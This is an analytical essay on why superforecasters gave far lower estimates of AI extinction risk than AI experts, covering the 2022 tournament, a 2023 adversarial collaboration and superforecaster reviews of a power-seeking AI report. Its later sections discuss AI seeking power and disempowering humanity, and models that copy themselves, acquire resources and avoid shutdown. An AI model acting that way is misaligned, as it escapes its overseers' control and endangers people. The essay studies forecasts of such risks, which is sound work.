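# Do superforecasters underrate transformative AI because they rely on historical base rates?

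## Superforecasters, base rates and the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people researchers picked for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year. In 2022 a large group of them estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts in the same exercise, about eight times as high. The superforecasters also expected advanced AI to arrive later and to speed up the economy less.

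People have argued about the reason ever since. Critics say superforecasters rely on how often things have happened before, which leads them to underrate a technology without precedent. Defenders answer that history is the right check on elaborate stories of doom. Both sides often conflate three separate questions: whether superforecasters got AI progress wrong, whether their reliance on history was the cause, and whether an error about progress means their risk estimates are wrong too.

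### Who superforecasters are

The term "superforecaster" goes back to a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the early 2010s. Rival teams assigned probabilities to questions about world affairs. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the topics ranged from the East China Sea to leadership turnover in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project won. Its best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. Superforecasters were the top 2% of the project's forecasters, according to the Longterm Wiki.

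Contests like this reward forecasters for being confident and right. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Over enough questions, luck evens out and the average score reflects skill.

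The resulting record covers a fairly narrow range of questions. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament. Karger's examples of typical questions were who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether protests would break out in a given country. Research supports the view that superforecasters stay accurate on such questions, but there is much less evidence about their accuracy on technology, over periods of decades, or on very unlikely events. Karger said that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%. Brier scores also barely distinguish between forecasts of very low probabilities. If humanity survives, a forecast of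 a 0.38% chance of extinction scores about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, a difference that one ordinary election question would outweigh.

### Base rates and the two views

Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly one in 50,000.

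That last number is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among past cases of a given kind. Those past cases, here the American population, are the reference class. A forecaster who starts from the one in 50,000 is taking the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out. But suppose the person keeps bees, has a severe allergy and never carries adrenaline. A forecaster who estimates the probability from those details is taking the inside view, which relies on the causes and particulars of the individual case.

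The line between the two is not always clear. Allergic beekeepers could also serve as a reference class, with a far higher base rate, so the forecast depends a good deal on which class the forecaster picks. Forecasters at least have records of stings. Karger conceded that we can learn something about this year's lightning deaths from last year's, but that no such data exist for extinction caused by AI.

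### How the tournament worked

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI and the rest in nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or long-run risk in general. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which cannot be right because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction.

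Neither group was a random sample. About 500 people applied for the expert places, and research assistants screened them for knowledge of the subject. Among the experts, 42% said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Karger also saw possible skews in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy to join a months-long project, and three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

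Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Throughout, participants wrote out their reasons, producing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), there were 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours each.

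Slow feedback made it harder to pay participants for accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already identified it as an obstacle to forecasting such risks. For the short-run questions, the Forecasting Research Institute held money in escrow to pay out in 2024 and 2030; its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions scored so far. Because a bonus in 2100 would motivate nobody, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Participants predict what superforecasters and experts will answer, without seeing those answers, and earn money for coming close. This is meant to reward accuracy because, if the target group is careful and well informed, the best way to guess its answer is to work out the truth.

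There is some evidence for the method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. One group was unpaid, another was paid for accuracy, and a third was paid for matching superforecasters. Both paid groups were more accurate than the unpaid one. The group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, superforecasters have a track record on short-run questions, so matching them is a sensible proxy for accuracy there. It is disputed whether the same holds for questions about the year 2100.

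Participants gave their own beliefs about existential risk without any reward for accuracy, and separately predicted other participants' answers for money. The institute's report mostly uses the unpaid answers, including for its headline figures.

### The forecasts

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Extinction meant that AI killed everyone or cut the population below 5,000. Advanced AI meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to expose the machine), answer questions competently across many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Forecasters also predicted when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the dangers of AI, would affirm that artificial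 general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

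The figures in the expert column come from few people. About 30 AI experts answered the two risk questions, but only nine gave a date for advanced AI and five answered the Bostrom question. The forecasts on economic growth show how much this matters. Participants were asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year by 2100. Superforecasters gave this a little under a 3% chance, while the AI experts' median was 25%. But when 23 AI experts answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5%.

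Both the superforecasters and the experts expected advanced AI within the lifetime of many people now alive, and their 90% ranges for its arrival overlapped heavily (2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters, 2029 to 2100 for the experts). Karger thought the two groups disagreed more sharply about what would follow from the technology.

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, about 0.004%. For extinction from nuclear war, the experts' estimate was around seven times the superforecasters', and for AI it was about eight times. The groups therefore disagreed much more about the risks for which the historical record doesn't supply a usable frequency. That fits the idea that the disagreement has to do with how each group reasons without base rates, though people who devote a career to nuclear or AI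 risk may also have been more worried to begin with.

The gap between these estimates is more reliable than the estimates themselves. Members of the public, asked separately, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the two groups' estimates. When the researchers showed them a list of rare events with known probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some were apparently just choosing the lowest number on the list, because when the researchers removed the lowest entries, several chose the new lowest. At the time of the interview, the institute had not run the same test on superforecasters or experts.

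### Doubt about timing and doubt about danger

Forecasters may give a low probability of extinction from AI because they doubt that sufficiently powerful AI will exist this century, or because they doubt that it would kill everyone if it did. The survey after the tournament helps to distinguish these reasons, because participants estimated the risk on the assumption that AGI had arisen by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or some equally profound change. The 78 superforecasters who responded had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and they put it at 1% under this assumption. AI experts went from 2% to 6%.

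Even when AGI was assumed, the superforecasters' figure was only a sixth of the experts', so their doubt is not only about timing. In the same survey, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and AI experts gave it 20%, a ratio of about 1.5. Multiplying this by the sixfold difference that remains once AGI is assumed gives roughly nine, which is also the ratio between 2% and 0.225%. On these figures, most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do.

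How much of the disagreement over extinction risk comes from timing depends on how advanced AI is defined. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which the survey tied to a year of more than 15% economic growth. Superforecasters gave that a 3.8% chance by 2070 and AI experts 15%, a fourfold difference. If it happened, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts at 3%. Under this definition, timing accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts.

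Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, and the answers were not always coherent. The superforecasters gave such a year of growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, though the chance cannot fall as the deadline moves later. Still, by either calculation, expecting powerful AI too late would explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction, because much of their doubt would remain if it arrived earlier. Extending the horizon to 2200, with AGI still assumed, raised the extinction estimate to 3% among superforecasters and 7% among AI experts.

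### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that debate would bring the sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Still, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. That halved the gap in percentage points but left the experts' figure at eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger put little weight on the change, since participants had influenced one another and events outside the tournament may have played a part. Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out.

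The quality of argument varied. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion is not evidence. Karger thought some conversations were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing over something neither understood. But poor debate probably doesn't fully explain why the two groups hardly converged. The institute later brought together 22 people with opposed views of AI risk, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments well, and their views hardly converged either.

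Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions that would not be resolved soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. This evidence concerns the participants who were worried about AI, and it does not show that superforecasters were free of the same bias.

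The reciprocal scores give the sceptics less support than they first appear to. Participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk, and superforecasters predicted those answers better than experts did. But the superforecasters' whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

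Participants could revise their tournament forecasts until 31 October 2022, so those forecasts do not reflect ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November. The institute was still collecting answers to its follow-up survey then, so the survey's estimates that assume AGI may partly reflect the release.

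## The case that history misleads forecasters about AI

The argument against the superforecasters has three premises. The first is that they estimate the effects of AI mainly from past cases. The second is that AI has no fitting reference class, or belongs in one that they neglect. The third is that the cases they use make their estimates too low, rather than too high or merely unreliable. If all three hold, superforecasters underrate how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be. Critics argue mostly about the second premise, but the other two are weaker than they look.

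### Earlier technologies and earlier hype

Peter McCluskey's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) describes how forecasters argued in the tournament of that name, in which he took part as a superforecaster. McCluskey was more worried about AI than most of the other superforecasters, many of whom suspected that its recent progress was the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. Sceptics also remembered that technologies such as the internet had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. They concluded from such cases that the boldest forecasts about an invention are usually mistaken.

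Suspicion of AI hype is the outside view applied to past claims about AI and about new technology in general. McCluskey found this suspicion understandable, since anyone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of overstatement, with real AI always about 30 years away. Industries rarely switch from decades of overstating their progress to understating it. McCluskey thought the AI industry had done so by 2022 but had little evidence at the time.

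McCluskey wanted to measure how much of human thinking the most general AI system could replace. McCluskey guessed that the share had risen from under 1% a decade earlier to around 10% in 2022, but could not support this with solid evidence. Even a firm figure might not have convinced a sceptic, because much of the mental work behind the Moon landings was calculation, and computers have since taken over nearly all such work without becoming generally intelligent.

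Forecasters relied on the historical record in other subjects too. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #21* (2023) quotes a July 2023 post about the tournament by the blogger Scott Alexander. He thought the experts and superforecasters had answered a question about the World Health Organization declaring an emergency mostly by looking at how often it had done so before. Alexander put the base rate for a catastrophic, non-engineered plague at about 25% a century, or 20% by 2100, while the experts forecast 8% and the superforecasters 4%.

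If the superforecasters started from that base rate, they cut it by four-fifths. Alexander found this reasonable because medicine and epidemiology have improved. Mowshowitz disagreed because the world now has far more people and conditions change much faster than in earlier centuries. A forecaster who makes such a cut is reasoning about causes as well as relying on past frequencies.

Sceptical participants also gave causal reasons for doubting that AI would kill everyone. Because extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, AI would have to reach uncontacted tribes, remote islands and billionaires' bunkers. It would also have to keep power plants running without the people who maintain them. One sceptic listed twelve steps on the way to extinction, including capable robots, governments willing to give up power, and a failure to monitor the AI. The sceptic suggested that the two camps differed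 over whether to give each step a probability of about 70% or 90%. Extinction is 28% likely if each of the twelve steps has a 90% probability, and 1.4% likely if each has a 70% probability. This calculation uses no historical frequencies, but it produces a wider gap than the one in the tournament.

McCluskey's main success at persuasion also concerned how AI might work. A colleague was mystified by how AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who gave causal reasoning a mathematical form, and the colleague began to think the problem might be solvable.

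The claim that superforecasters rely on past cases is only partly right. It fits their doubts about AI progress and economic growth better than their doubts about extinction, which many of them also supported with inside-view arguments.

### Choosing the reference class

Some critics accept the use of base rates but think superforecasters put AI in the wrong class. They say the argument they hear most from superforecasters is that new technologies have hardly ever threatened humanity with extinction. The critics think a machine more intelligent than people would be more like a new species than a new tool. Other human species and many animals died out after *Homo sapiens* spread.

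An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a forecaster starts with the whole history of *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, without extinction. The observed frequency of extinction is zero, but that doesn't prove extinction is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids an estimate of zero. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts its probability in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

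The formula comes from treating every value of *p*, the chance of extinction per century, as equally likely at the start. A run of *n* centuries without extinction has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a long run makes low values of *p* more likely. Averaging the values of *p*, each weighted by that probability, gives 1/(*n* + 2). For 3,000 centuries, this is 1/3,002, or about 0.03% per century.

Now suppose the forecaster gives 5% weight to a different reference class, species that met a more capable species, and that 30% of these died out within a century. The 30% is made up, since nobody has compiled a list of such meetings. The combined estimate is 0.95 × 0.03% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 1.5%, which is 46 times the figure from human history alone.

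| Weight on the species class | Chance of extinction per century |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.33% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 15% |

The combined estimate depends far more on the weight given to the species comparison than on the estimate from history. If *Homo sapiens* were only half as old, the estimate from history would double, but the combined estimate at 5% weight would rise only from 1.53% to 1.56%. Doubling the weight to 10% would almost double the combined estimate. The rows for 1% and 10% happen to fall close to the tournament medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. That doesn't show that either group reasoned this way, but two people who agree completely about the historical record can still differ by about that much, even if both consider the species comparison unlikely to be right.

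The species class also has problems. Rats, crows and cattle have lived alongside people for thousands of years, and counting them would lower the 30% figure. People also design AI systems, can test them, and can decline to build them, which no species could do with its rivals. A critic who puts AI in this class assumes that it will have aims of its own and the means to pursue them against human resistance. These are inside-view claims about how AI will work, and the critic has to argue for them. A superforecaster who classes AI as a new technology likewise has to argue for the assumption that it will remain a tool.

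### From no precedent to high risk

If the critics are right that no reference class fits, the superforecasters' estimate lacks historical support. The critics would still need another argument to show that the true risk is higher.

McCluskey's own forecasts show what can happen without a usable historical record. In the tournament, McCluskey first put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than human activity at 0.01%. The organisers then told another participant that an alien invasion would count. McCluskey considered that aliens might be policing our part of the galaxy from within about ten light years, and might become nervous this century about humanity's ability to settle other star systems. McCluskey raised the estimate to 2%, about 500 times the median of either group. No historical frequency rules this scenario out, but few participants took it seriously. Readers who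 find the increase absurd have some sympathy with the superforecasters' reliance on base rates, whatever they think about AI.

A better reason for critics to expect a higher number is that the superforecasters' predictions fit together badly. Alexander had considered how the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 might change the forecasts. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since summer 2022. Scaling the superforecasters' 2.13% by the same factor would give about 5%. But Alexander wrote that the main news since 2022 was that AI might come sooner, and most participants already expected AGI by 2100.

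Mowshowitz thought this was too generous to the superforecasters. If they expected AGI this century, their other forecasts for 2100 should have reflected it, but Mowshowitz saw no sign of this in, for example, their temperature forecast. AGI might bring better power plants or cheap ways of removing carbon from the air. Mowshowitz thought it incoherent to predict that the world would build machines as clever as people and then carry on much as before, and felt safe ignoring risk estimates from anyone who predicted this.

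Superforecasters' growth forecasts support this criticism better than the temperature forecast does. Their median forecasts gave a 74.8% chance of AGI by 2100, as judged by Bostrom, but a little under a 3% chance of even one year of growth above 15%. If such growth requires AGI, these medians imply only about a 4% chance of it once AGI exists. McCluskey, however, thought something short of AGI could produce such growth.

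A forecaster can still consistently expect low growth after AGI. Personal computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics, and a sceptic can argue that firms and governments will also be slow to hand work over to AI. But that argument assumes people will adopt AGI at their own pace, like earlier technologies, and critics dispute that assumption. The case that history misleads superforecasters is most convincing here, on AI's economic effects. Arguing for a higher chance of extinction requires further claims about what goals such an AI would pursue and whether people could stop it.

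### Ignorance, effort and selection

Apart from any reliance on base rates, superforecasters may have given low estimates because they knew too little about AI. McCluskey thought many had not looked closely enough at recent progress to see why anyone took it seriously. McCluskey was hardly more impressed by the experts, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. In McCluskey's view, many of the changes of mind during the tournament may have come from poorly informed people persuading each other.

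McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, and others reported the opposite. One sceptical participant complained that most of the participants worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. Another sceptic, competing as a superforecaster, had a doctorate in it. If ignorance were the main cause of their scepticism, sceptics who studied the subject at length should have raised their estimates considerably. In a 2023 study designed to test this, they barely did.

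Low effort is another possible explanation. The discussion phases lasted nearly three months, but McCluskey thought they stopped being very useful after a couple of weeks. The organisers assigned each participant at least 15 questions and encouraged them to take on more, so few people spent long on the most important ones. McCluskey would rather have concentrated on when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass human ability. The software also scattered new comments over many pages and hid forecasts from other participants when people entered them in the wrong order, as they often did.

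Other participants' memories differ. One said that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, which was barely better than an ordinary internet argument. A member of the same group held that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. In another group, perhaps a fifth were still talking after the first round. But a participant from a different group remembered several detailed, well-supported rationales and plenty of discussion of AI, which did not change people's minds. These recollections come from people who chose to comment on the tournament afterwards, so they do not show how common low effort was.

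Low effort is compatible with the base-rate explanation, because it could be why history had so much influence on the forecasts. Someone with no time to study a question still has to give a number, and the easiest assumption is that the future will look like the past. If low effort was the cause, superforecasters would need more time and better discussion, but they could keep their usual method.

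Uneven dropout may also have mattered. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, so superforecasters made up 88 of the 159 people who answered the question about extinction from AI. McCluskey suspected that this put mild peer pressure on the AI experts. The AI experts' forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the debate. McCluskey thought the drop probably meant something important but could not tell what. It may reflect the answers of very few people, since only two AI experts answered a related question about the computing power such an experiment would use.

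Some people also doubt that the organisers chose participants strictly enough. Two participants questioned their own credentials. One said they were not a superforecaster but believed the organisers had counted them as one. The other had no forecasting experience, was surprised to get in, and assumed they had been classed as an expert. If the organisers in fact classed both as experts, loose selection would weaken the experts' higher estimate rather than the superforecasters' lower one.

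Even strict selection of forecasters might select for the wrong skill. On one view, the skill a question requires depends more on how specialised and complex it is than on how far off the answer lies. A chess master will predict the best move better than any superforecaster, and an experienced grantmaker will probably better predict which charity will use its money well. Long-run forecasts about AI fall somewhere between chess and geopolitics, and nobody knows quite where. However, the comparison with chess is slightly too generous to AI experts, because chess masters have won thousands of competitive games, while nobody has a comparable record of forecasting how AI will affect the world over decades.

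### Whose judgement counts

Some people who follow AI risk closely conclude that superforecasters' opinions about it should hardly affect anyone else's. They would defer to people with a good record on the exact subject, or to people from a field such as mathematics, where others can check the work for errors. They would also defer to anyone who keeps producing sound arguments, or who is honest and far more intelligent than they are. They say superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI, and they point to the forecasters' record of underestimating AI's progress on benchmarks. Mowshowitz also saw almost no reason to change any estimate because of the tournament, and took it mainly as evidence that it is hard to get people to engage seriously with these risks.

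Alexander was more troubled by the results. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, against 0.3% to 5% in the tournament, and asked whether the results required a change of mind. One reason to resist was that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had not really encountered the arguments before. Even a smart person might not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion, in between dozens of other questions. Alexander also considered a compromise in which people act on the outside view but keep their own inside-view estimate. Otherwise each person adjusts to everyone else's adjusted opinion, and the group counts the same evidence several times.

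Defenders of the superforecasters reply that nobody has a proven record on everything the question involves, including technical progress, regulation and the spread of new technology. They add that critics should be less confident in their own reasoning too when nobody can check the answers. They would trust several fairly independent judgements over one person's inside view. Superforecasters' judgements are not very independent of one another, but neither are those of people who worry about AI.

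The sharpest objection is that critics of the superforecasters argue in a circle. A critic has views about how to reason well about AI, finds that superforecasters reason differently, and concludes that they reason badly. The critic is then using their own opinion to decide whether to listen to people who disagree with it.

One critic accepted part of this but denied that it is a fault. Sound arguments are one good reason to defer to someone, and people can only judge arguments with their own understanding. Someone who finds the superforecasters' arguments weak can therefore reasonably say that this reason to defer is missing. Other reasons, such as a good record, might still apply, and the critic had addressed those separately.

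That answer explains why someone who already accepts the comparison with a new species may reasonably ignore superforecasters who reject it. But it doesn't give superforecasters a reason to accept the comparison, or help an undecided reader choose between the two sides. Track records are more useful for that, because both camps can check them without first agreeing about how AI works. Even so, a forecaster who has predicted benchmark scores well may not be good at predicting extinction, and judging how far that skill carries over requires choosing a reference class again.

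## The case for base rates when a catastrophe has no precedent

With no past AI catastrophes to count, a forecaster can still look at how fast new technology has usually spread, or how often predictions of disaster have come true. Superforecasters who gave low estimates did both. They also had practical doubts about how an AI would kill eight billion people.

### Reasons to expect survival

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the views of eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who spent two months of 2023 debating people worried about AI. Many of the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. One said old technology tends to last longer than predicted because people are attached to it or still find it useful. Others expected a long tail of jobs that only people could do, as has happened with self-driving cars. The median sceptic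 gave a 20.4% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of cost, caution or something else. The median among the worried participants was 4%.

Sceptics in the 2022 tournament doubted that an AI could reach everyone, and one team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara alone. Another team thought an AI fighting for control would have reason to attack governments and armies, but no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. Worried participants replied that an AI could kill these people without targeting them, for instance by using up the resources they live on.

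This argument applies mainly to extinction. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the other group's was 32%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would cause mass death at all.

The sceptics' case relied on people responding to danger. Some tournament forecasters thought people underrate defence when they have no base rate for it. Others doubted that any government would let an AI launch nuclear weapons, since the government would gain little from faster decisions and a misread sensor could be fatal. Events during the 2023 study gave some support to the view that people respond to danger. Three of the worried participants lowered their estimates because, just after GPT-4 came out, governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. But societies mostly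 learn from accidents they survive, and some tournament forecasters warned that sudden progress might leave few chances to learn.

The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. One cited the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail in 2000 because software stored years as two digits. But programmers spent years fixing the fault, so their work may explain the lack of serious failures as much as exaggerated fears do. The record of failed doomsday predictions is also skewed, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Predictions of lesser disasters are a fairer test, since people would survive to record the correct ones.

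Another sceptic cited Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the first superforecasters, to support the view that forecasts this far ahead are very unreliable. But Tetlock and colleagues later found, in a 2023 study of slow-moving trends in world politics, that experts could beat simple extrapolation from base rates even over 25 years on at least some kinds of question, though their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which Tetlock co-wrote, states, however, that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. If so, there is reason to doubt a forecast of 0.1% as well as one of 25%.

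### Multiplying the steps

The tournament sceptic who listed twelve steps to extinction was multiplying probabilities, and the product falls quickly even with fewer steps. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A story can therefore sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Several sceptics in the 2023 study considered this their main disagreement with the other side.

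Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that broke the argument for AI risk into six such steps. It concerns highly capable AI that can make plans and understands how to gain power. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists 21 superforecasters among the reviewers. They first answered alone in September 2022. They then debated the questions as a team, more superforecasters joined, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with the superforecasters' final medians.

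| By 2070, assuming the rows above | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
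| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology. Their median answers in the first three rows multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but those in the next three multiply to only 0.5%, against Carlsmith's 25%. Their overall product was low because they were confident that people would contain the damage and doubted that losing power to AI would necessarily be a catastrophe. That doubt is partly a judgement about values. If they had given Carlsmith's answer on whether it would be a catastrophe, the product of their six medians would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

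Their overall estimate of 1% is five times that product. Some mismatch is normal, because multiplying the median answers for each step doesn't necessarily give the median overall estimate. Critics also suspect that splitting an event into steps biases people towards low answers, because they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. One reviewer's six initial answers multiply to 0.4%, yet they put the overall risk at 15%.

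An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out extremely capable, and that each of five steps is 95% likely if it does and 45% likely if it doesn't. Each step then has a 70% chance on its own, but the chance of all five is about 40%, because each step that happens makes it more likely that the AI is extremely capable. Someone who multiplies 70% by itself five times ignores this and gets 17%.

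The more basic reply is that survival may also require many things to go right. Developers may have to work out how to control AI, apply the solution even when it costs them money, and stop reckless competitors. If survival needs five such successes at 70% each, its chance is 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of catastrophe. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued along these lines and put the risk above 77%. A participant in the 2023 study called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

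Multiplying probabilities can't show which default is right, because that depends on whether escaping the danger once ends it. If one effective safeguard would protect people permanently, a catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, and the sceptics have framed the problem correctly. If every new system and developer brings the danger back, people have to avoid catastrophe each time, and even a 1% yearly risk compounds to about 53% over 75 years. Developers will probably keep building new systems, which makes the second case more likely, but the yearly risk could fall because people may also get better at controlling them.

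Both sides in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to predict the end of a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. Their opponents, who compared AI to a more capable species, thought it extraordinary to assume that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

### Eight weeks of argument

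The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The organisers chose eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and explained their reasons well. They also recruited eleven concerned AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Several of these participants had good public records on short-run forecasts.

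The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. Participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030.

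| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Powerful AI meant AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

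Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said the reason was the political reaction to AI. Another lowered their estimate because of a base rate, after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

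The groups agreed almost exactly on how likely powerful AI was by 2100 but differed by 405 years on when AI would displace humans. The bar for displacement was high, because AI needed at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Sceptics also thought that AI might remain a tool, lack capable robots, or gradually merge with people. Still, they left a long gap, 350 years, between AI that beats people at nearly all mental work and AI that displaces them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, thought the sceptics were "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. This is fairly direct evidence that reasoning from history influenced their forecasts, though it does not show that the forecasts were wrong.

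The groups' forecasts were closer when the questions covered longer periods and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising. The crux that best brought the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

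To measure how much the answer would reduce disagreement, the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. In the pair with the median result, the two estimates of the probability of catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become more worried and the sceptic would hardly change their estimate. A negative finding would narrow it to about 19. Given how likely the pair thought each finding was, the answer would be expected to shrink the gap by only about 5%.

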